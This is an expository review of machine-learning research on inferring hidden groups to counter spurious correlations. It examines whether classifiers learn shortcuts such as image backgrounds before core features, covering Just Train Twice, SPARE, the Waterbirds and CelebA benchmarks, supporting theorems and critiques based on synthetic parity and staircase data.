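# The assumption that shortcuts are learned before core features when hidden groups are inferred without annotations

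## How a model's mistakes are used to guess hidden groups, and what this assumes

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs such as photographs or sentences into classes. It learns from labelled examples and can exploit any property that predicts the label in them, even one unrelated to what the label means. If nearly all the cows in a photo collection stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, a model can sort the photos using only the ground, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

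Several training methods prevent such failures, but they work best when every training example is annotated with the misleading property, and these annotations are usually missing. Group inference methods guess them from the behaviour of a first, ordinarily trained model, most simply from its mistakes. They assume that the model learns the misleading property before the property that defines the class. If it does, then for a while its mistakes should fall on the examples where the two properties point to different classes. Researchers disagree about how often this assumption, the shortcut-first premise for short, holds outside the datasets on which they developed the methods.

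### Waterbirds and the basic terms

Much of the work uses one dataset of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards) from landbirds (all other species). The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, the land backgrounds bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background and 5% on the other, which gives 4,795 images in four groups:

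| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues give the total and the size of the smallest group, which is 56 waterbirds on land. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) list all four counts as above. Other papers swap landbirds and waterbirds. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest group, 73% of the images, as waterbirds on water, when it is landbirds on land. The same swap appears in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) and in a table in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky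 and colleagues, 2021).

The bird is the core feature, meaning the property of the input that defines the class and still predicts it when the data change. The background is a shortcut, or spurious attribute, which correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. A group is the set of all examples with the same class and the same shortcut value. The shortcut predicts the right class in the majority groups (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water) and the wrong class in the minority groups. The correlation strength is the share of training examples in which shortcut and class agree, here 95%.

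Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all n training examples,

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\ell_2(\theta)+\dots+\ell_n(\theta)}{n},$$

where the loss ℓ_i(θ) measures how badly the model does on the i-th example, an input x_i with label y_i. A model that looked only at the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly and get all 240 minority images wrong. An average conceals this, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it fitted every training image, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group.

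Four other datasets recur in this literature:

- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces; the class is blond or non-blond hair and the shortcut is gender, with 1,387 blond men as the smallest group.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences; the class is whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence.
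- CivilComments has online comments; the class is toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, for example a religion.
- Colored MNIST has images of handwritten digits; the class depends on the digit's shape, and the shortcut is its colour.

If every training example has a group label, one can balance the groups, either by discarding examples until all groups are as small as the smallest or by drawing from each group equally often. Another option is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the average loss of whichever group does worst. Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing by discarding came within 1.7 points of group DRO in worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

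Both remedies require someone to know the shortcut in advance and annotate it in every training example. If the examples are comments, someone must record every identity that each comment mentions.

### Just Train Twice

A method of 2021 shows the usual way round this expense in its simplest form. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, started from an observation in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. An ERM model that had made only one pass through the Waterbirds training images already classified 86.2% of them correctly, but only 7.1% of those in its worst group. If a briefly trained model fails on the minority groups to this extent, its failures can stand in for the missing group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) turns the idea into four steps:

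1. Train a first model by ERM for T steps and stop.
2. Run it over the training set and collect its error set E, the examples that it misclassifies:

$$E=\{(x_i,y_i)\ \text{such that}\ \hat f_{\text{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}$$

3. Make a new training set in which each example in E appears λ_up times and every other example once.
4. Train a final model by ERM on the new set.

Here f̂_id is the first model, which Liu and colleagues call the identification model. Repeating the examples has the same effect as giving them more weight in the loss, so the final model minimizes

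$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With λ_up = 1, this is ordinary training. The limit T keeps the first model weak, because a large network trained for long enough fits every training example. The error set would then be empty, leaving no examples to upweight when training the final model.

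On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used T = 60 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and λ_up = 100, the number of copies made of each image in the error set. Sixty epochs can still count as early because their first model trained at a hundredth of the learning rate that Sagawa and colleagues had used for the one-epoch model. If the error set held exactly the 240 minority images, about 19 copies of each would balance them against the 4,555 majority images. A hundred copies of each would make 24,000, and the background would then mismatch the bird in 84% of the new training set. Real error sets also contain majority images, so the best factor cannot be calculated from the group sizes alone, and Liu and colleagues found it by trial. Their final model reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy, against 72.6% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO with the true groups.

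Other methods keep the two stages but use the first model differently. Learning from Failure (2020) trains two models side by side, one deliberately biased towards easy examples, and gives an example more weight when the biased model's loss on it is relatively high. GEORGE (2020) clusters the internal features of an ERM model and treats the clusters as groups. SPARE clusters the model's outputs after the first epoch or two. All of these methods depend on the first model treating majority and minority examples differently. Their developers usually explain this difference by saying that the shortcut is easier to learn.

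### Five claims inside one premise

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, write the premise as a formal assumption. Let y be the true class, a the class to which the shortcut points, and ρ the correlation strength. They assume that after the first round of training the model's prediction equals a with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. The model then misclassifies a majority example with probability ε and a minority example with probability 1 − ε, and Bayes' rule gives the share of minority examples in the error set E:

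$$P(a\neq y\mid E)=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the minority makes up about 72% of the misclassified examples, roughly fourteen times its 5% share of the training data. On Waterbirds, this would mean roughly 235 misclassified minority images and 91 misclassified majority images. The minority share is sensitive to ε because the majority is so large that even a low error rate produces many misclassified examples. The share falls to half at ε = 0.05 and to about a third at ε = 0.10.

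The assumption describes the first model at one moment. It leaves open how the model came to that state, how long the state lasts and how anybody would recognize it. Spelled out for a method such as JTT, the premise contains five claims:

1. The first model learns the shortcut before the core feature.
2. There is a clear interval in which it has learned the shortcut and has not yet learned the core feature.
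3. Its errors, losses or internal features show the difference between majority and minority examples.
4. The training data contain minority examples.
5. Someone can tell when to stop the first model.

Whether a network learns the shortcut first depends on how easy each feature is to learn, which has at least two parts. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Hermann and colleagues, distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In data with clean labels and some minority examples, a shortcut is by definition less predictive than the core feature, so it must be more available to be learned first.

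A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much more. It concerns the margin, a number that is positive when the model leans towards the right class and zero at the start of training. For a majority example the margin first grows at the rate

$$\frac{\beta_c}{2}+\frac{\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2},$$

where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut and α is the correlation strength. For a minority example the shortcut pulls the other way and the second term changes sign. The model therefore starts out by getting worse on the minority only if β_s(2α − 1) is greater than β_c. At a correlation strength of 95% the shortcut has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, and at 75% it has to be twice as strong. Below that threshold the minority examples improve from the beginning,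 if more slowly than the majority.

Even when a network learns the shortcut before the core feature, the gap between the two may be too short to help in guessing the groups. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, made two versions of an image dataset, one with a shortcut that networks learn quickly and one with a shortcut that varies more from image to image and takes longer to learn. Networks learned the shortcut before the core feature in both versions, but JTT reached 63.5% worst-group accuracy with the fast shortcut and only 55.8% with the slow one. Balancing the true groups gave a better result on the slow version (69.9%) than on the fast one (64.4%), so the slow version was not a harder task in itself, and JTT's lower accuracy there probably came from the guessed groups. In contrast,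 environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which looks for the split of the data that most violates an invariance condition, did slightly better on the slow version.

The interval can also end without the model learning the core feature, because a large network can memorize minority examples by fitting their individual details. Idrissi and colleagues show this with an artificial problem in which each input has one core feature, one shortcut and 1,200 features of pure noise. They scaled the features so that the model would learn the shortcut much faster than the others. The ERM model used the shortcut to separate the majority examples, then used the noise to fit the minority ones, and it performed poorly on new minority examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a "transient window", after which the training loss is near zero on both majority and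 minority examples and no longer separates them.

Even when a model follows the shortcut, its mistakes may not identify the minority groups. Liu and colleagues' error set for Waterbirds contained many waterbirds on water, a majority group, and they suspected this was because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. In CelebA, non-blond women are a minority group in Liu and colleagues' sense because they go against the link between women and blond hair. Yet they are the largest group in the training set, with 71,629 images, and the first model got nearly all of them right. Using internal features instead of errors may not reveal the groups either. LaBonte and colleagues describe a widely held hypothesis that ERM models also learn the core feature but give the shortcut too much weight in the last layer. If so, a clustering method could divide the data by either feature. Kumar takes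 a fully trained model, blurs each training image and records whether the prediction changes, on the reasoning that memorized examples are more fragile. This method doesn't require a distinct early period of shortcut learning or a choice of when to stop training, but it still requires the model to have fitted the majority by the shortcut.

Guessing groups from mistakes requires minority examples in the training data, which is easy to overlook because all the usual benchmarks have some. If every waterbird stood on water and every landbird on land, ρ would be 1 and the formula of Garg and colleagues would give a minority share of zero, whatever the value of ε. A first model stopped early would still misclassify some examples, and JTT would still repeat those examples in training, but they would all be majority examples. Other methods designed for such data train several models to disagree with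 one another. LaBonte and colleagues note that these do less well when the correlation is incomplete.

The mistakes also depend on the stopping time, T, because a model stopped almost at once makes mistakes that are close to random and one stopped late makes hardly any. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that, for earlier group-inference methods on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy peaked at 79% when the first model stopped at exactly the right time and fell to 68% when it did not. Liu and colleagues chose T by measuring the final model's worst-group accuracy on held-out validation images whose groups they knew.

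## The view that harmful shortcuts are learned first

Group inference needs the shortcut-first premise to hold only for shortcuts that harm the final model, and defenders of the premise argue that networks learn these shortcuts early. If a shortcut is harder to learn than the core feature, the network fits the training data with the core feature and gains little from the shortcut. Its accuracy on the minority groups stays high, so there is no need to find them. If the shortcut is easier to learn, the network relies on it and fails on the minority groups. But because the shortcut is easier, the network also learns it first, and its early mistakes point to the minority examples. If this argument is right, group inference fails only when the final model already does well on the minority groups.

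### Swapping the core feature and the shortcut

The main experiment behind this argument comes from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). They coloured the handwritten digits of MNIST so that each of the ten digits had its own colour in 99% of the training images and one of the other nine colours in the rest. They then trained networks either to name the digit, with colour as the shortcut, or to name the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. The test images combined every digit with every colour equally often, so neither helped predict the other. For comparison, Nam and colleagues also trained networks on data without the correlation.

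They repeated the experiment with Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, each altered by one of ten corruptions such as fog, frost or pixelation. The table gives the test accuracies.

| Task | Shortcut | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Name the object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
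| Name the corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

Nam and colleagues call a shortcut malignant if training on the correlated data lowers accuracy on the balanced test set, and benign if it does not. Colour is malignant for a network learning to recognise digits, but digits are benign for a network learning to recognise colours, even though the correlation is the same. A second set of corruptions, mostly noise and blur, gave the same pattern. Nam and colleagues concluded that a shortcut is harmful only when it is easier to learn than the core feature.

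The network that scored 50.34% on the balanced test set had learned a good deal about digits, the core feature, even though the shortcut was malignant. A model that used only colour would score 10%, because colour and digit match in one image out of ten. This network classified about 45% of the mismatched images correctly.

The conclusion may look circular, because Nam and colleagues infer which feature is easier from the damage it does. The last column of the table provides a partial check. Without any correlation, the networks learned colours more accurately than digits and corruptions much more accurately than objects, and in both pairs the malignant feature was the one they learned better. But these gaps in difficulty are wide. When Nam and colleagues varied the spread of the colours tenfold, accuracy on digits stayed between 49.7% and 51.0%, presumably because colour remained far easier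 than shape. Varying the severity of the corruptions moved accuracy on objects between 35.4% and 22.7%, but a severe corruption also obscures the object, so this changed the difficulty of both features.

The evidence linking a shortcut's harm to when it is learned comes from the training losses. With a malignant shortcut, the loss on majority examples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on minority examples rose at first and began to fall only once the majority loss was close to zero. It rose because a network that is learning to read colours becomes more confident in the wrong digit whenever the colour is misleading. With a benign shortcut, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. Minority examples could therefore be identified by their higher loss when the shortcut was harmful, and Nam and colleagues used this gap to weight examples in their training method.

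### Why an easier shortcut gets ahead

Several theorems explain this order. They all concern simplified networks and data, and they differ in how much of the training process they cover.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on a squared loss. Each input is a sum

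$$x_i=v_c+v_s+\xi_i$$

of a core feature v_c, a shortcut v_s and random noise ξ_i, where the features are vectors at right angles to each other. Early in training such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and one can work out how much each feature contributes to its output. After t steps, leaving out small error terms, the contributions towards class c are

$$\text{core feature: } A\,t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad \text{shortcut: } A\,t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

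Here A combines constants such as the learning rate, n is the number of training examples, and n_c is the number in class c. The shortcut value s occurs in n_{c,s} examples of that class and n_{c′,s} examples of the other class. Both contributions are proportional to time, and the shortcut's contribution is also proportional to its correlation with the class.

In Waterbirds, water backgrounds appear behind 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, a difference of 873, and there are 1,113 waterbirds in all. For the water background to be learned faster than the waterbird, its squared length ‖v_s‖² must therefore be at least about 1.3 times that of the bird. For land backgrounds and landbirds, the factor is only about 1.07, because few waterbirds appear on land.

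Yang and colleagues deduce that the outputs for majority and minority examples of the same class diverge. A water background pushes the output for a waterbird towards the right class and a land background pushes it away, while the bird contributes the same amount either way. The outputs within a class therefore separate once the shortcut's effect exceeds the noise. Misclassification requires more, because the shortcut must also outweigh the core feature. In their discussion, however, Yang and colleagues also list a shortcut of greater magnitude than the core feature as a condition for separating the groups at this stage.

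Their second theorem concerns a later moment, when the linear approximation has converged. It uses the noise-to-signal ratio R = σ/‖v‖, which measures how much a feature varies between examples relative to its size. For a majority example, the contribution of the core feature to the output is then at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c},$$

where R_s belongs to the shortcut and R_c to the core feature. The labels are +1 and −1, so if the shortcut is ten times less noisy than the core feature, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14. The network can already classify the majority by the shortcut, and little error remains from which it could learn the core feature. Yang and colleagues argue that the network keeps this reliance for the rest of training, but the theorem itself covers only the one moment.

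The theorem assumes classes of equal size and a minority share that shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Both theorems require more training examples and more hidden units than input dimensions. They also assume that the linear approximation stays accurate when the network receives a core feature or a shortcut on its own. Yang and colleagues checked this last assumption on Colored MNIST.

If the two classes are equally large and each feature's strength is its squared length, the contributions in Yang and colleagues' first theorem lead to the threshold β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, by Arda Fazla and Abolfazl Hashemi, gives the same threshold.

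Fazla and Hashemi work in the neural tangent kernel regime, which idealizes the network as infinitely wide and keeps each training example's influence on its outputs fixed. They assume that separate sets of parameters process the core feature and the shortcut, that every example has the same feature strengths, and that the untrained network on average favors neither class. Under these assumptions, the expected margin becomes positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example as soon as training starts. The theorem guarantees that this lasts for some time, which supports the claim that the shortcut is learned first. However, it does not give the length of that period, so it does not establish whether the period is long enough to use for inferring groups.

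In an extension, Fazla and Hashemi let the feature strengths differ between examples. The loss on minority example k then rises at the start if

$$\beta_{s,k}\,S_s>\beta_{c,k}\,S_c,$$

where S_c is the sum of the core strengths over the whole training set and S_s is the corresponding sum for the shortcut, with minority examples counted negatively. A minority example with a faint shortcut or an unusually clear core feature can therefore improve from the beginning. A large, sharp picture of a gull in front of a few blurred trees might be such a case. Even if the premise holds for a dataset as a whole, some minority examples may never enter the error set.

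Fazla and Hashemi compared the theory with an ordinary image network trained on Waterbirds. When they showed it birds and backgrounds separately, its outputs settled much faster for backgrounds than for birds. They also trained a linear model on an artificial problem whose inputs are two numbers, β_c y and β_s a, where y is the class and a is the class the shortcut indicates. They report that the learned behaviour changed where their condition predicts. This is only a loose check of the threshold, because how fast a feature gains influence in a linear model depends on the square of its scale, so their theorem would put the boundary at β_s²(2α − 1) = β_c².

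Other proofs cover networks that are not close to linear. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a two-layer convolutional network rapidly learns the shortcut while its response to the core feature stays close to its random starting value.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the training process further. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The class is −x₁x₂, so it depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone carries any information about the class, so a network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut and equals the class in a share 1 − λ of the examples, where λ is the minority share. All the other numbers are noise. Stochastic gradient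 descent (SGD) trains both layers of a network with one hidden layer, updating it on a small batch of fresh examples at each step.

In the first phase of training, the weights for the shortcut and the core feature both grow exponentially, and nothing yet slows the core feature's growth. But the shortcut also receives a constant push at every step, about √d times the corresponding push for the core feature, ignoring logarithmic terms. Here d is the number of inputs, so the factor is about 100 when there are 10,000 inputs. The phase lasts a number of steps proportional to log log d divided by the learning rate. By the end, the network's predictions follow the shortcut on nearly all examples.

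In the second phase, the shortcut suppresses the core feature. The network now classifies majority examples confidently, so they contribute little to the updates. As this confidence increases, the core feature grows exponentially more slowly. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and zero on the minority after roughly as much training as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut.

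This full result requires the minority share to shrink faster than 1/log d, so it describes data in which the shortcut almost always holds. For a constant minority share, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove only the first phase. In simulations with 100 input numbers and a large enough minority share, the shortcut grew first and then weakened. Several hidden units learned the XOR rule around step 500. By the end, some hidden units carried the core feature and others still carried the shortcut.

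For group inference, a network that learns the shortcut first and the core feature later is the convenient case, as long as the gap is long enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the gap with an idealized model of a single hidden unit. If the core feature starts with a small weight w₀, it overtakes the shortcut after a time of about

$$\tau^*=\frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*},\qquad \gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

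The gap is roughly three times as long at a correlation strength of 99% as at 95%. LaBonte and Muthukumar also point out that the first model in JTT must train at least until the first phase ends, since its mistakes may not match the minority before then. Memorization sets no maximum training time in their analysis, because the network never sees the same example twice.

### SPARE: separating the groups in the first epochs

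SPARE (separate early and resample) is the method that Yang and colleagues built on their theory. It clusters the early model's outputs separately within each class. The number of clusters comes from silhouette analysis, which measures how much closer the examples lie to their own cluster than to the next one. SPARE then continues training on batches in which it draws each example with probability

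$$p_i=\frac{w_i^{\lambda}}{\sum_j w_j^{\lambda}},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\text{size of the cluster containing example } i}.$$

The exponent λ, unrelated to the minority share above, controls how strongly the method favours small clusters and also comes from the silhouette analysis. Unlike JTT, SPARE can find a minority example that the first model classifies correctly, provided the model's output for it differs enough from the outputs for the rest of its class.

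In the 2024 comparison by Yang and colleagues, SPARE reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, against 83.1% and 81.5% for JTT. Better groups account for only part of this gain. When Yang and colleagues gave SPARE's Waterbirds groups to JTT's second stage, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, with a spread of 3.6 points between runs. The remaining 5.4 points came from how SPARE samples examples once it has the groups.

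Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes to which nobody had deliberately added a shortcut. They trained a network from random weights and examined the clusters after two, four, six and eight epochs. At the eighth epoch, the clusters divided the insects by whether they appeared with green leaves, and the network was misclassifying many frogs as insects. The researchers then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand to measure how well the methods did. SPARE found 92.8% of the minority images, and JTT found 82.6%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% with ordinary training to 92.3% with SPARE.

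This is better evidence for the premise than another result on Waterbirds would be, because the correlation occurred naturally and did harm. But Yang and colleagues found the shortcut by looking at early clusters, so they could only have found one that the network learns early. The experiment doesn't estimate how many harmful shortcuts appear later.

### What the error sets of Just Train Twice contained

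The most direct test of the premise is to compare a first model's mistakes, called the error set, with the true groups. Liu and colleagues did this for JTT on four datasets, using group labels that the method had not seen. They defined the worst group as the one on which an ordinary model had the lowest accuracy. Recall is the share of this group that is in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to this group.

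| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The worst group is overrepresented in every error set, about sixteenfold on Waterbirds but only about twofold on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI figures imply that the error set contained around 30% of all training examples, so a random set of that size would have included around 30% of the worst group, compared with the two thirds actually found. The mistakes still partly reflected the shortcut, since contradictions with a negation word, which the shortcut classifies correctly, were about five times rarer in the error set than in the training data.

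For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues also report how overrepresented each group was. Combined with the group sizes, this gives approximate counts for an error set of about 257 images:

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |

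More than half of the error set came from the majority groups, and the first model classified about half of the minority images correctly. This pattern is consistent with a model that uses the background but also tends to predict landbirds, the more common class. Class mattered even more on CelebA, where blond women, a majority group, made up about three quarters of the error set.

JTT could still work with such a rough guess because it did not need to find every minority image. Liu and colleagues repeated the images in the Waterbirds error set a hundred times, which reduced the share of training images whose background matched the bird from 95% to about 61%. This made the shortcut a poor predictor of the class, even though the error set missed about half of the minority images.

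Liu and colleagues also tested whether the mistakes helped because they revealed the groups or because they picked out individually difficult images. They replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group and retrained the final model. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, from 86.7% to 86%. The benefit therefore came from the error set's group composition rather than its particular images, as one would expect if JTT works by guessing groups.

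The result of a second change to the error set is harder to explain by the premise that shortcuts are learned first. When Liu and colleagues removed all waterbirds on water from the set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, even though these images belong to a majority group. The images probably helped because waterbirds are the rarer class. This suggests that some of JTT's success on Waterbirds came from correcting class imbalance, which helps whether or not the network learns the shortcut first.

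### What remains to be shown for features of similar difficulty

The evidence is strongest where the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature, as colour is easier than shape and a single number is easier than XOR. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) likewise found in *Complexity Matters*, using Boolean functions and related datasets, that JTT and SPARE identified minority examples well when the shortcut was much easier. Defenders of the premise also need the harm to disappear at least as quickly as the signal in the first model's behaviour when the two features become closer in difficulty.

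Fazla and Hashemi's theory suggests that this may not happen for every kind of signal. If the two features are equally strong and the correlation strength is 95%, their condition fails, and the expected margins of minority examples improve from the start, but those of majority examples improve nineteen times as fast. A method that compares losses or outputs could still detect this difference, while one that relies on mistakes might find few minority examples. The network may still use the shortcut, because it has learned both features.

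Joshi and colleagues' experiment with a slower shortcut already suggests such a problem, because JTT did much worse there than training with the true groups. To answer this, defenders would have to measure each feature's difficulty independently of the harm, then narrow the difference in difficulty in small steps. At each step, they would have to show either that ordinary training does about as well on the minority groups as training with the true groups, or that the first model reveals those groups clearly enough to make up the difference in performance.

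## The view that the standard benchmarks make the premise look general

Critics of the shortcut-first premise accept that networks learn the background first on Waterbirds and the colour first on Colored MNIST. But they object that researchers have tested the premise mostly on such datasets, where the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel argue that this bias in the benchmarks creates the separate early phase of shortcut learning on which JTT and SPARE depend. When they made the two features closer in difficulty, the phase disappeared but the shortcut still did harm.

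The way researchers choose benchmarks may add to the bias. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) holds that ordinary training must fail on a benchmark. This is sensible, since a method cannot show an improvement if ordinary training already succeeds. But the paper also notes that networks use a shortcut if it is simpler than the core feature, so the requirement favors benchmarks with easy shortcuts. This does not matter if harder shortcuts are harmless, so critics need cases in which the shortcut is only slightly easier than the core feature and still does damage.

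### Features with adjustable complexity

To find such cases, Qiu, Kuang and Goel built artificial data. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s divided into three blocks. The core feature is a function of the first block and determines the class, the shortcut is a function of the second block, and the third block is noise. Because the two functions use separate blocks, the researchers could make either more complex without changing the other. To set the correlation strength p, they drew each example with probability p from the inputs on which the functions agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. They judged complexity by how a network learns each function, not by the harm the shortcut does.

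They used two kinds of function. A parity multiplies all the numbers in its block, so it is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. A staircase adds up the products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and gives +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The degree of either function is the number of inputs it uses. With three inputs the two functions look like this:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Staircase | Parity |
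|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A network that has learned only x₁ predicts the staircase correctly in six of the eight rows but the parity in only four, which is no better than guessing. A network can therefore learn a staircase one product at a time, gaining a little accuracy at each step, whereas a parity's inputs are useless until the network combines all of them. Qiu, Kuang and Goel consider staircases closer to real data, partly because the loss falls in a similar way during training. This evidence is only suggestive, since similar loss curves can have different causes.

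### A separate phase with parities but not with staircases

The main experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, fresh examples at every step and a correlation strength of 90%. The shortcut was a parity of degree 4, and the core feature was a parity of degree 10. The network's agreement with the shortcut rose sharply before it had learned the core feature. JTT and SPARE identified the minority examples well on data of this type. Qiu, Kuang and Goel report that Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and a common dataset of paired images behave similarly.

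Their analysis of the first training step shows how the shortcut's head start depends on complexity. It measures how much more strongly the step changes the weights on relevant inputs than the weights on noise. For a shortcut of degree s and a core feature of degree c, the shortcut's signal divided by that of the core feature is

$$(2p-1)\,\frac{|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}|}{|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}|},$$

where the numbers ξ_k come from the majority function (the sign that most inputs share) and shrink as k grows. For 21 inputs and p = 0.9, the shortcut's signal is about 16 times as strong if the degrees are 4 and 10, but only 1.3 times as strong if they are 8 and 10. The factor 2p − 1 also reduces the shortcut's effect in the theorem of Fazla and Hashemi, so both analyses make the premise conditional on how complex the shortcut is and how often it holds.

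With staircase functions of degree 7 and 14, the network learned the simple products of both functions first and the complex ones later. It therefore learned the two features in parallel, and there was no point at which it had learned only the shortcut.

To measure how this affects group inference, Qiu, Kuang and Goel used the Jaccard score. If A is the set of examples that a method assigns to the minority and B is the true minority, the score is the size of their overlap divided by the size of the two sets together:

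$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Identical sets score 1 and sets with no members in common score 0. Two sets of equal size score 0.5 when they share two thirds of their members.

The researchers then made two harder datasets. One has 60,000 training examples, with a shortcut staircase of degree 10 and a core staircase of degree 14. In the other, each input joins a small photograph of a cat or dog, which gives the class, to one of a truck or car, which serves as the shortcut. The correlation strength is 95%. The usual version of this dataset uses a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut. On both datasets, the Jaccard scores of JTT and SPARE stayed below 0.5 regardless of when the first model stopped training.

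A method can succeed with a Jaccard score below 0.5. On Waterbirds, the error set that Liu and colleagues obtained had about 257 images, including about 117 of the 240 minority images. Its Jaccard score is therefore about 0.31 (117/380), yet JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy with it. Accuracy after the second stage is better evidence of whether a method works. When Qiu, Kuang and Goel trained final models with the best guess from any stopping time, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the photographs. Random guessing gives about 50%.

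They also report how closely each model's predictions follow the core feature when the shortcut is uninformative. Converted to accuracies, their results are:

| Training | Hard staircases | Hard photograph pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on data without the correlation | 88% | 85% |
| Ordinary, on data with the correlation | 78% | 69% |
| The same, then last layer retrained on balanced groups | 81% | 78% |
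| Existing debiasing methods | 35–64% | 39–58% |

The correlation lowered performance by 10 points on the staircases and 16 on the photographs, so these shortcuts were malignant in the sense of Nam and colleagues. Retraining with balanced groups recovered part of the drop, but the existing methods made it larger. These results are direct evidence against the argument that any shortcut harmful enough to matter also reveals the minority groups.

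The experiment does not isolate the cause, however, because the hard staircases differ from the parities both in the kind of function and in how close the two degrees are. A staircase of even degree also gives +1 more often than −1, because the researchers count a sum of zero as +1. At degree 14 the split is about 60 to 40, so the first model's mistakes may partly reflect unequal classes. Since the researchers designed both datasets to be difficult, the results show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

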